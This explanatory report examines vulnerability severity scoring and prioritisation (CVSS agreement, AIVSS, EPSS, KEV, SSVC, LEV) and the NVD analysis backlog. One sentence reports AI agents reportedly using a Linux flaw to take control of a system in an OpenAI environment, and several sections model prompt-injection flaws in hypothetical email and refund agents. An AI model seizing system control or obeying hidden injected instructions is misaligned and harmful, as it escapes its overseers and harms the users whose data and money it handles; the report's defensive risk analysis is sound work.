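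Three of the office's cybersecurity specialists divided up a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities so that two of them would score each one. They finished 69. In 8 of those (12%), both specialists chose the same option for all eight CVSS 3.1 metrics. The test didn't use NIST's scores.

Matching on all eight metrics is a strict standard. If two scorers agree on each metric 76% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all eight about 12% of the time (0.764⁸ ≈ 0.116). NIST's comparison in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/09/2025* (2025) shows a similar rate for single metrics, with GitHub and NIST choosing the same option for 238 of 320 metrics (74%) across 40 vulnerabilities. The 12% is also uncertain because the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

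Scorers can also disagree about a flaw and still reach the same score. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Red Hat decided that the attack was complex but needed no privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack decided that it was simple but needed high privileges. The formula gives 7.7 for both assessments, so the scores alone don't show the disagreement.

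The test therefore doesn't show how often the specialists would have put a vulnerability in a different severity band, or how NIST's analysts would have performed. NIST replied that its analysts receive several months of training and that it double-checks all scores. The Inspector General's office also tried an AI model and reports similar inconsistency, but gives no figure.

The office used the result to argue that NIST should mostly stop scoring vulnerabilities that already have a score. That may be sensible if analysts have more urgent work, but it doesn't follow from the disagreement, because when two specialists often reach different conclusions, a single score is less reliable and a second opinion is more useful.

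### When one body does the scoring

For years NIST scored nearly every vulnerability, and many tools used its score by default. Baines found that the NVD listed NIST as the primary source for 97% of about 120,000 scored entries. Qualys and Tenable, two large security companies, use CVSS scores in their own ratings.

A single mistake can then spread to many tools. Baines gives the example of a flaw in Webmin, which is software for managing servers. NIST scored the flaw at 9.8, as if an attacker didn't have to log in first. An attacker does, and correcting that mistake lowers the score to 7.2. Users of any tool that copied the 9.8 would have seen the flaw rated as critical. A company that checked a second such tool would not have discovered the mistake, because both tools would have shown the same score.

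curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg ran into this when he saw the NVD's scores for curl on GitHub. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023), he describes asking GitHub's staff to filter them out, without much hope that they would listen to one complaining maintainer.

Scores from a single scorer are easier to compare than scores from hundreds of CNAs with different habits. If NIST always assumes the worst when information is missing, its scores are too high, but they may still rank vulnerabilities in roughly the right order. This consistency doesn't help a company with a rule such as "repair everything above 9.0 within a week", because scores that are all slightly too high will create a lot of unnecessary urgent work.

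Having only one scorer also hides disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of CNAs that typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric fell from 48% for entries up to January 2025 to 16% for entries from February 2025 to March 2026. They see this as a real improvement, possibly due to better descriptions. But they counted a CVE with only a CNA's score as agreement, because many users would assume that the NVD had accepted the score. NIST was adding fewer second scores during this period, and in April 2026 it announced the end of routine rescoring. The measured disagreement would therefore have fallen even if the judgments of CNAs and NIST analysts had differed as much as before.

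Software that predicts scores may also partly learn how a particular organisation scores. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a language model that predicts a vulnerability's CVSS metrics from its description. When they tested it against the scores of Wordfence, a CNA that specialises in the WordPress website software, its accuracy on the user interaction metric fell by about 40%.

### Why copied scores add nothing

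Asking several people for a score helps because their mistakes can cancel out. It helps less when they make the same mistakes.

Suppose that *k* scorers are right on average, that each has errors with variance s², and that the correlation between any two scorers' errors is *r*. The variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r) / k).

The variance of the summed errors is the sum of *k* variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing it by k² gives the formula.

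If a typical error is 1.5 points, then s² is 2.25. With four independent scorers (r = 0), the variance of the average is 2.25 / 4 = 0.56, so the average has a typical error of 0.75 points. If one scorer sets a score and the other three copy it, r is 1 and the typical error is still 1.5 points. The table gives the typical error of the average, in points.

| Number of scorers | Independent (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Copies (r = 1) |
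|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.50 |

In the middle column, a hundred scorers do only about as well as two independent ones. Adding scorers also doesn't correct a mistake they all make in the same direction, such as always assuming the worst.

Scorers can share errors without copying each other's scores. For the runC flaw, Red Hat and SUSE used the same description and both judged the attack complex. The NVD and Canonical used another description and both judged the attack simple. On that metric, the four scores are closer to two independent opinions than four. Similarly, if the same language model scores a flaw five times, all five scores may rest on the same misunderstanding.

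Copying is hard to spot from the scores alone. Zhang and colleagues found that CNAs and the NVD were more likely to agree when the NVD had published first. The CNAs may have adopted the NVD's score or reached the same one independently. An aggregator can better guess whether a score was copied if it records when each score appeared and what the scorer had read. When a database only passes on another scorer's score, the aggregator should count the two as one opinion.

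### Combining different scores

Suppose five people independently score the email assistant at 6.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.8 and 9.8. Different answers on the points that the first two scorers disputed could produce all of these scores. The aggregator could combine the scores in several ways.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 9.8 | One exaggerated score decides the result |
| Median | 7.5 | Copies can outvote independent scorers |
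| Fixed order of trust, supplier first | 6.5, if that is the supplier's score | Nobody corrects the supplier's mistakes |
| Range | 6.5 to 9.8 | Software that needs one number can't use it directly |

Taking the highest score as a precaution pushes scores up as more people take part. If scorers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so a flaw that deserves 6.5 would usually get around 8.2. When this happens to most flaws, high scores no longer help anyone decide what to repair first.

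The median ignores a single extreme score. It also avoids a problem with averaging. According to an analysis by a Dr Hovsepyan, reported by SecurityBrief US, CVSS scores are ordinal numbers and so unsuitable for arithmetic. On this view, a 9 is worse than a 6, but nobody has shown that the step from 6 to 9 is the same size as the step from 3 to 6. When the number of scores is odd, the median avoids this problem because finding it requires only their order. But the median doesn't protect against copying. If three more databases repeat the 9.8, the median of the eight scores rises to 9.3, and the flaw moves from high severity to critical without any new information.

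A fixed order of trust is simple and easy to audit. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisations set explicit tie-breaking rules of this kind. A company could trust the supplier on attack complexity, because the supplier knows the code, and an independent scorer on impact, because the supplier has an interest in understating it. It would then have to calculate a new score from the combined judgements.

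Showing the range is best for a person who has time to look into it, especially if the entry also explains why scorers disagree. A technician who reads "6.5 to 9.8, because scorers disagree on whether the assistant can delete mail" knows what to test. Most vulnerabilities won't get that much attention, so it is reasonable to give automatic tools the median of the independent scores and send vulnerabilities with a wide range to a person.

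### What severity means for an AI system

CVSS works best when a particular version of a product either has a flaw or doesn't, but AI systems often behave differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose a hidden instruction works on the email assistant in 3 of 100 attempts. CVSS has no field for that success rate. One scorer might call the attack complex because it usually fails. Another could just as reasonably call it simple, because an attacker who can send 100 messages has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent.

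Low success rates are also hard to measure. If an engineer tries the attack 20 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. A report marked "could not reproduce" is much more useful if it includes the number of attempts.

Harm to groups causes a different problem. The hiring model that underrates women doesn't leak, alter or block anything in the sense CVSS uses, so all three impacts are "none" and the score is 0.0, whether the model affected ten applicants or a million. A scale for AI harms would have to account for the number of people affected. Somebody would then have to decide how many lost interviews are as bad as one serious injury, which more careful measurement can't settle.

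The system may also change after someone has scored it. The company behind a hosted chatbot can update its model or filters without giving users a new version number. An attack that worked in 40% of attempts in March may work in 2% in April, or in 60% if an update makes the chatbot refuse less often. The severity score for such a flaw therefore describes the system on the date it was tested. A useful entry would include that date, the exact prompts, and the number of attempts and successes, so that others could repeat the test later.

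### AI-specific scales

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to account for the traits of AI agents. In the 2025 draft, version 0.5, the scorer gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use and how unpredictable it is. The sum of these ten scores is averaged with the CVSS score, then multiplied by a factor of at most 1, which is lower if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

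This reflects that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that sends payments than in one that only writes summaries. However, the averaging can also lower the score of a severe flaw. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9 and the agent's traits add up to 5, the result is at most 7. The score drops because the agent is only moderately independent, even though the CVSS score may already reflect what an attacker could do with the flaw. A trait such as unpredictability also describes the whole agent, so it raises the score of every flaw in that agent, including those an attacker can exploit every time.

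Scorers can also disagree on each of the ten traits. No one seems to have published a test of how often two people give the same flaw the same AIVSS score. Repeating the Inspector General's test with AI flaws would cost little, and would be worth doing before companies use the scores to set deadlines.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm. These include harms that CVSS leaves out. But because the tracker rates harm that has already happened, a dangerous flaw can get a low rating if nobody was hurt, so the ratings can't replace scores for flaws.

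MIT says that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figures but says that an article is forthcoming. The claim is hard to interpret without them, because two experts may not agree very often. When Wunder and colleagues' participants used CVSS, they agreed poorly on the attack vector for both Chrome and Acrobat. A model that agreed with human scorers no better than that would be unreliable.

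One of the tracker's charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any of the 13 categories, so a single mistaken rating can make an incident appear severe. If the model wrongly rated a harm as severe 2% of the time, and its mistakes were independent across categories, about 23% of incidents with no severe harm would appear severe (1 − 0.98¹³). The real figure may be higher or lower, because nobody outside the project knows the error rate and the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Readers can partly avoid the problem by filtering the tracker to show one kind of harm at a time.

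## Deciding what to fix first

A severity score measures how much damage an attack could do, but not how likely one is. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes notes on current security threats, compares two vulnerabilities, one scored 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks and one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. The second is more dangerous in practice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on the vulnerability rated 9.8 would cost a company $1 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year. An attack on the one rated 6.5 would cost $100,000 and has a 20% chance. The expected losses are $1,000 and $20,000, so the company should fix the 6.5 first. Severity still matters: if the first attack would cost $1 billion, its expected loss would be $1 million and the order would reverse.

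Companies have to choose which vulnerabilities to fix first because they can't fix them all. More than 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites estimates that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month and that only about 5% of all vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. Many companies could therefore keep up if they knew which 5% to fix.

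The table below lists four tools that help them choose.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEV catalog | Evidence of attacks | A list of exploited vulnerabilities | Security companies, vendors and others; CISA decides |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Traits of a vulnerability, exploit code, mentions on the web | The probability that someone will observe exploitation in the next 30 days | Companies that monitor their customers' networks |
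| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | Answers to a few questions | A decision, such as "Act" | Partly public sources, partly the organisation using it |
| Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) | Past EPSS scores | The probability that someone has already observed exploitation | The same companies as for EPSS |

### The KEV catalog and its deadlines

CISA adds a vulnerability to the KEV catalog if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, failed attacks count as exploitation, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations don't count.

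CISA's KEV catalog is small but growing faster than before. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reported 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025. CISA includes only vulnerabilities that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, so a company that uses other software may find little of its software there.

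US federal agencies must fix listed vulnerabilities by a deadline. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its earlier rules with a directive that bases the urgency of a fix on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. Agencies have three days if every answer indicates the highest risk, while some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04*, but only the agency can answer the first.

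Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks. CISA listed both on the same Friday, but one had to be fixed by the following Monday and the other eleven days later. Since both are in the same product and on the same list, the difference in deadlines probably comes from automation or control. An attacker needs an account and local access to exploit the more urgent flaw, which would normally lower its severity score. The attackers got around this requirement by combining the flaw with two others, one of which gave them access without logging in.

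### SSVC

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which includes CERT/CC, developed SSVC with CISA in 2019. An analyst answers questions along the branches of a decision tree instead of calculating a score. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists five questions for the agency's version: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control they would gain, whether they can automate the attack, how widely essential services depend on the product, and how the attack could harm the public.

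The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means fixing it on that schedule but watching it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. Other organisations can use different decision trees, since a software maker deciding when to write a patch has different concerns from a hospital deciding when to install it.

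SSVC makes the reasons for a decision easy to check. If two analysts disagree, they can find the question they answered differently. But analysts still have to answer the questions in the decision tree themselves, and someone who guesses that attackers can't automate an attack may reach the wrong decision.

### EPSS

The EPSS model is trained on attacks that monitoring companies detect on their customers' networks. It identifies traits associated with those attacks, such as whether an attacker can exploit a flaw remotely and whether exploit code is public. The company Empirical Security generates the scores, and FIRST publishes them.

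The EPSS model doesn't use a vulnerability's own attack history as an input, so a vulnerability already under attack can have a low score. When the developers tried adding that history, the model gave low scores to nearly every vulnerability without a recorded attack, which made it less useful for predicting new attacks. The developers advise users to rely on evidence of exploitation when they have it and on EPSS otherwise.

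The group that advised on the third version had more than 170 expert members, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). CERT/CC objects that members can't see important details of the model or formally oversee its development. It also warns that the public scores depend on donated data and work, which could stop if a few key people withdrew.

### Estimating past exploitation

Mell, then at NIST, and Spring, at CISA, proposed LEV to find vulnerabilities that may be missing from the KEV catalog. They take a vulnerability's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since its first score and calculate

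LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores. Each bracket is the probability of no observed exploitation in one period, and the product is the probability of none in any period. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, they reduce its score in proportion.

A flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy, for example, never scored above 0.16 over its twenty periods, but its LEV was 0.70. Several hundred vulnerabilities had an LEV of almost 1, and many of them weren't in the KEV lists that Mell and Spring tested. The missing ones would be good candidates for CISA to investigate.

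Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound, because past attacks make further attacks more likely than EPSS scores indicate. But LEV could also be much too high. If attackers exploited the same 50 of 1,000 similar flaws every month and never touched the other 950, an EPSS score of 5% for each flaw would be right on average. After twenty months, though, LEV would be 64% for each flaw (1 − 0.95²⁰), which implies about 640 exploited flaws instead of 50. The formula should use the chance of an attack on a flaw that hasn't been attacked before, but EPSS doesn't separate those flaws from the rest.

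Real flaws are less extreme, and Mell and Spring acknowledge that dependence between scores could cause errors of unknown size. For CVEs published since February 2022, LEV implies that 4.7% have been exploited, close to the 5% from earlier research. For all CVEs it implies 14.6%, but the older scores are less reliable.

LEV also can't replace the KEV catalog. Even a list of every vulnerability with an LEV above 0.1 would include at most 60% of the catalog. Mell and Spring suggest using the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV, and 1 if the vulnerability is in the catalog. This catches more exploited vulnerabilities, but it mixes past attacks with predicted ones, so a cataloged vulnerability that attackers abandoned years ago would still score 1.

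### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a rule selects vulnerabilities:

coverage = exploited flaws the rule selects / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws the rule selects / all flaws the rule selects

Suppose a company has 1,000 open vulnerabilities and attackers later exploit 50 of them. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Later exploited | Coverage | Efficiency |
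|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 500 | 37 | 74% | 7% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 80 | 36 | 72% | 45% |
| In the KEV catalog | 10 | 8 | 16% | 80% |
| EPSS of 10% or more, or in KEV | 84 | 39 | 78% | 46% |

If the company has time to fix 100 flaws, it can fix everything the combined rule selects, including 39 flaws that attackers would have exploited. If it picks 100 at random from the 500 with high CVSS scores, it will fix about seven flaws that attackers would have exploited (37 × 100 / 500).

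The KEV catalog misses 42 of the 50 flaws, but it is a good place to start because most of the ten it lists turn out to matter. The combined rule misses 11. Coverage counts those 11 equally, whether they are on a forgotten test machine or in the payment system, so the company still has to consider severity and exposure.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar contrast in real data. Fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing 50.7% of all CVEs, with a coverage of 74.6% and an efficiency of about 6%. An EPSS threshold with roughly the same coverage selected only 6% of CVEs and had an efficiency of 47%. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) had found a similar efficiency, 5–7%, for the same CVSS threshold.

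The current version of EPSS is version 5, which Empirical Security scheduled for release on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure of how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Efficiency has probably improved as well, but the announcement gives no figures for coverage or efficiency. All these EPSS results come from the company that runs the model, so an independent test would be useful.

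A new version can also change which flaws a fixed threshold selects. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one vulnerability's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June. The new model probably caused the rise, though the page doesn't give a reason. A company with a threshold of 0.5% would have started treating this flaw as urgent that day, perhaps without any new sign of an attack. Companies should check their thresholds after each new version.

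### Why the signals depend on one another

All of these tools except parts of SSVC depend on someone noticing attacks. In the Ivanti case, CISA listed the flaws only after the security company Volexity discovered the attack and told Ivanti. EPSS couldn't have warned anyone beforehand, because it scores only published CVEs. The attack could also evade Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering, so a customer whose check found nothing might still have had an intruder.

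Missed attacks can also distort predictions. If no monitoring company can detect attacks on a certain kind of flaw, the training data will contain no attacks on it. The model may then give such flaws low scores, which gives defenders less reason to look for attacks. Testing the model against data from the same companies wouldn't reveal the mistake. The published coverage figures therefore describe only observed exploitation.

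The KEV catalog, EPSS and LEV are related, so a flaw that is missing from the catalog and has low EPSS and LEV scores hasn't passed three independent checks. LEV is calculated from EPSS, and the catalog may miss the same attacks as EPSS. The catalog also affects how much people learn about a flaw, since NIST now prioritizes listed vulnerabilities for analysis.

### What could do this for AI flaws

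There doesn't seem to be a public equivalent of the KEV catalog for AI flaws in general. CISA has added at least two AI-related flaws to the catalog, both in ordinary code. One, added in November 2026, is in MONAI Label, AI software for annotating medical images, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*. The other is a Linux flaw that AI agents had reportedly used to take control of a system in an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026).

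A jailbreak would rarely qualify for CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, because it usually has no CVE identifier or clear remedy. CISA also defines exploitation as running malicious code, which is a poor fit for an attack written in plain English.

The AI databases only partly fill the gap. A company can't compare MITRE ATLAS's techniques with its installed products the way it can with the KEV catalog. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that AVID doesn't currently cover deployment, and they found that AIID's optional labels are often missing. AIR, the registry of agent failures, probably comes closest, with 110 records of real-world attacks, though it relies on published sources. OWASP ranks broad types of risk, so a developer can't use its ranking to decide which of two prompt-injection flaws to fix first.

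The best evidence of misuse is probably in private logs. A company that hosts a model can record prompts and answers, while the business that built an application on it can see which files the application opened or which payments it made. Finding an attack may require both sets of logs. If people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer normally can't see how they use it.

EPSS works because several monitoring companies contribute data on the same numbered vulnerabilities. AI companies could similarly report each month whether they had detected attacks on a particular flaw, without sharing users' conversations. They would need a shared identifier for each flaw. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, so the reports would need to be interpreted with care.

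Until such data exists, reproducibility can help show how practical an attack is. If the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction in 3% of attempts, an attacker who can try only ten times before the provider closes the account has about a 26% chance of succeeding. If new accounts are free, that limit offers little protection, so a report should also mention the cost of another attempt.

The number of affected models matters most to a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn. Reports should also give the number tested, because "three of three" suggests a much wider problem than "three of twenty". Finding a flaw in three products built on the same model is weaker evidence that it is widespread than finding it in three separately trained models. A business that uses only one model mainly needs to know whether that model is affected.

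Reach means how many people use a system and what it can do to them. It is especially important for harms without an attacker, where the probability of exploitation doesn't apply. If a hiring model wrongly rejects 1% of 2,000 applicants a month, each month of delay in fixing it harms another 20 people. At an employer that screens 50 applicants a month, the same flaw would wrongly reject one person about every two months.

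### One flaw in three products

In this hypothetical case, three organisations use the same software library to build AI agents. The library has a prompt-injection flaw that lets hidden instructions succeed in 3% of attempts. Nobody has yet seen a real attack. The decisions below use CISA's SSVC labels, but they are judgements, not results from its official decision tree.

| | Museum guide | Law firm's email assistant | Online shop's refund agent |
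|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply hidden instructions | Staff who write the catalogue | Anyone who emails the firm | Any customer |
| What the agent can do | Answer questions about exhibits | Read client files and draft replies for a lawyer to approve | Issue refunds without approval |
| Likely harm | Wrong answers | A confidential detail in a reply | Repeated theft |
| Decision | Track | Attend | Act |

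A thief could write a program to send the shop 1,000 messages and expect about 30 to work. An attack on the law firm succeeds only if a lawyer also overlooks the leaked detail. If lawyers miss one bad draft in ten, about three of 1,000 attempts would succeed. That many strange emails would probably attract attention. The firm might still choose "Act" if its files include the address of a witness in hiding, because a single leak could be worse than all the stolen refunds.

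Even before the library's developer releases a fix, the shop can reduce the danger by having an employee approve each refund. If attackers start exploiting the flaw in other shops, the law firm should reconsider its decision, since someone now has a working attack. The museum has less reason to hurry unless it lets the guide read visitors' files or sell tickets.

The library's developer has to write only one fix, and its urgency should depend on the most dangerous product that uses the library. The developer may not know about the refund agent unless the shop mentions it in a report.

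## Analysis backlogs: the National Vulnerability Database since 2024

NIST's analysts, who list the products affected by each entry in the National Vulnerability Database, have been behind since February 2024. Many scanners rely on these lists to find vulnerabilities, and a company can't decide how urgently to fix one that its scanner has never found.

### How a backlog grows

The size of a backlog depends on three numbers:

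new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − completed analyses

If 4,000 entries arrive in a month and analysts complete 3,500, the backlog grows by 500. Temporary staff could clear it, but it would start growing again as soon as they left.

The table applies this to the NVD. The last column shows what would have happened if NIST had kept trying to analyse every entry at its 2025 pace.

| | 2025 | 2026, up to 13 November |
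|---|---|---|
| Backlog at the start | About 21,000 (arithmetic) | Over 27,000 (count) |
| New CVEs | About 48,000 (count) | About 100,000 (count) |
| Completed analyses | Nearly 42,000 (count) | About 36,500 (assumption) |
| Backlog at the end | Over 27,000 (count) | About 90,000 (arithmetic) |

The Stack reports 48,185 new CVEs for 2025 and NIST reports nearly 42,000 analyses, so the backlog must have grown by about 6,000 that year. The starting figure of 21,000 also fits the evidence for 2024. According to *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), NIST analysed 130% more CVEs in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 18,000 analyses in 2024. Trend Micro (2026) counts roughly 40,000 new CVEs for 2024, which would have left about 22,000 unanalysed.

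NIST couldn't have solved the problem in 2026 by working a little faster. Through the end of 2025, it had never completed more than 5,000 analyses in a month, and even at that rate it would have had a backlog of about 75,000 by mid-November 2026.

Organisations report slightly different CVE totals, but the differences are too small to affect the argument. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites counts of 100,222 by the security company VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 by the website CVE.ICU the next morning. For 2025, CVE.ICU has 48,150, while FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, observed 49,972, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

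### How far the forecasts fell short

In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By April, Gamblin, who works at Cisco and helps produce FIRST's forecasts, expected 70,135. In June, FIRST revised its forecast to about 66,000, according to Gamblin and Leverett's *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (2026).

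VulnCheck's count had reached 100,222 by 13 November, with almost seven weeks of the year left. That was 69% above the February median, 43% above Gamblin's April forecast and 52% above the June revision, but still inside the February interval. The NVD had 45,207 new entries by 27 July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), which implies an average of about 500 a day between the two dates. At that pace the year would end near 124,000, above the interval's upper limit.

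The February forecast was more accurate in the early months than its makers, Gamblin and Leverett, suggested. They wrote that CVEs were running 46% above it, but Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calculates that percentage from a yearly total of 43,757, not the published median of 59,427. The count for January to April was 20,293, close to a third of the published median (19,809).

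The large forecasting error came later. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Gamblin's revised model couldn't predict this increase because it used data up to the end of April and assumed that CNAs would keep publishing in much the same way.

### The lapsed contract and the missed promise

NIST relies on one contractor for nearly all of its NVD analysis. In January 2021 a larger company bought that contractor, which made it ineligible for a new contract because NIST had reserved the work for small businesses. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST managers knew this by July 2022 and needed a replacement by February 2024. NIST didn't award the new contract until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

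NIST also lost funding during the change. CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's funding, and didn't renew the payment for 2024. According to the Inspector General's office, the head of the responsible division was unwilling to ask for more, and NIST's leaders transferred funds only after analysis had been at a near standstill for over a month. NIST replied that the division did ask for more and received one-time sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Both accounts could be true if the division made its requests after analysis had nearly stopped, but NIST didn't give the dates of the requests.

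In May 2024, NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Inspector General's office puts the backlog at about 13,000 at the start of June 2024. Press accounts date this figure less exactly. For example, Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives it for when the new contract was in place and NIST had made its promise.

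To clear 13,000 entries in four months, NIST had to analyze 3,250 a month in addition to new arrivals. The Inspector General's office calculated that NIST needed about 6,200 analyses a month in total, which allows for roughly 3,000 arrivals. With every analyst fully trained and working only on the NVD, NIST could have managed around 5,300. The promise was therefore impossible to keep from the start, and NIST could have found this out by doing the same calculation. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

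### Two agencies doing the same work

CISA started an enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. Like NIST's analysts, CISA's add severity scores, weakness types and references. They also answer some of the questions in the SSVC decision tree. At first they listed affected products too, but they stopped in December 2024, partly because it took most of their time. That left NIST as the only federal source of these lists.

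CISA had invited NIST to collaborate and to issue a joint statement, but NIST did neither. The two agencies used the same contractor. The Inspector General's office found at least 21,000 cases up to December 2025 in which both agencies had done the same task for the same vulnerability. This duplication cost NIST about $200,000.

That sum, about $10 per task, would have paid for only a small part of the missing work. The delay in using CISA's work probably did more damage. NIST's system couldn't show which organisation had supplied a piece of data, so NIST refused to use CISA's work until March 2025, ten months after it became available, and the backlog kept growing in the meantime.

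### The Inspector General's other findings

The office published its evaluation in May 2026. It found that NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and had set no new date for clearing the backlog after missing the first one. Managers also continued to give analysts other tasks, such as answering emails.

NIST said it prioritised the most dangerous vulnerabilities. The office tested this on 226 vulnerabilities that NIST had not yet analysed when CISA added them to its KEV catalog between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to analyse 34% of them. The office chose that limit itself, as NIST had never set one. The result is compatible with NIST's statement that its backlog contains no KEV vulnerabilities, because the late analyses could still have been completed.

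Severity scoring and product lists took an estimated 80% of the analysts' time. The office estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by doing less scoring, since nearly 80% of CNAs already included scores. It based this estimate partly on its test of scoring agreement.

The office also criticised NIST's communication. NIST's public dashboard showed wrong figures for at least four months in 2025, and by the end of that year NIST had made no announcement about the backlog for more than nine months. In a survey, 90% of respondents were dissatisfied with how often NIST gave updates, and 75% relied less on the NVD than before. The respondents had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD in April 2024, so they were probably more critical than the average user. Still, 80% of them agreed that the NVD supplies data they can't get elsewhere.

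NIST accepted all six recommendations but called the evaluation unfair and incomplete. Its lawyers pointed to a law that requires NIST to assign severity metrics to vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Inspector General's office replied that the law doesn't require a CVSS score for each one. NIST also argued that the contract lapse had coincided with a surge in vulnerability discoveries due to AI. More discoveries would help explain why the backlog kept growing, but not why analysis almost stopped in February 2024.

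### The policy of 15 April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that NIST now prioritises vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, and in critical software as defined by a 2021 presidential order. CISA adds only a few hundred vulnerabilities a year to the KEV catalog, so nearly all of the workload must come from the other two groups.

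The same day, NIST announced the end of routine rescoring, though it may still step in when a score clearly doesn't fit the facts. When somebody changes an entry NIST has already analysed, NIST repeats the analysis only if it knows the change matters.

NIST moved every unanalysed entry from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, though it may still analyse some of them if it has time. The formula for the backlog therefore needs a fourth term, for entries that leave the queue without an analysis. If 27,000 entries are waiting and NIST relabels 25,000 of them, the official backlog falls to 2,000, but scanners still lack data on 27,000. Comparisons of the NVD backlog before and after April 2026 need to include the "Not Scheduled" entries.

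### The first two months

Bos's measurements cover 15 April to 15 June. The company behind the post sells complete enrichment data to NVD users, so it gains customers if the NVD looks inadequate.

| CVEs published in the two months | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, without rejected entries | 13,441 | 100% |
| Given priority by NIST | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Scored by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

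NIST mostly intended the low share of scores, because it no longer rescores entries that already have a score. The 1,583 priority entries without an analysis are more worrying. Some had only just arrived, but NIST analysed about 3,400 priority entries a month, compared with about 3,500 entries a month in 2025. It may also have analysed some older entries, which Bos's figures leave out. The policy seems to have shortened the queue by admitting fewer entries rather than by speeding up the analysis.

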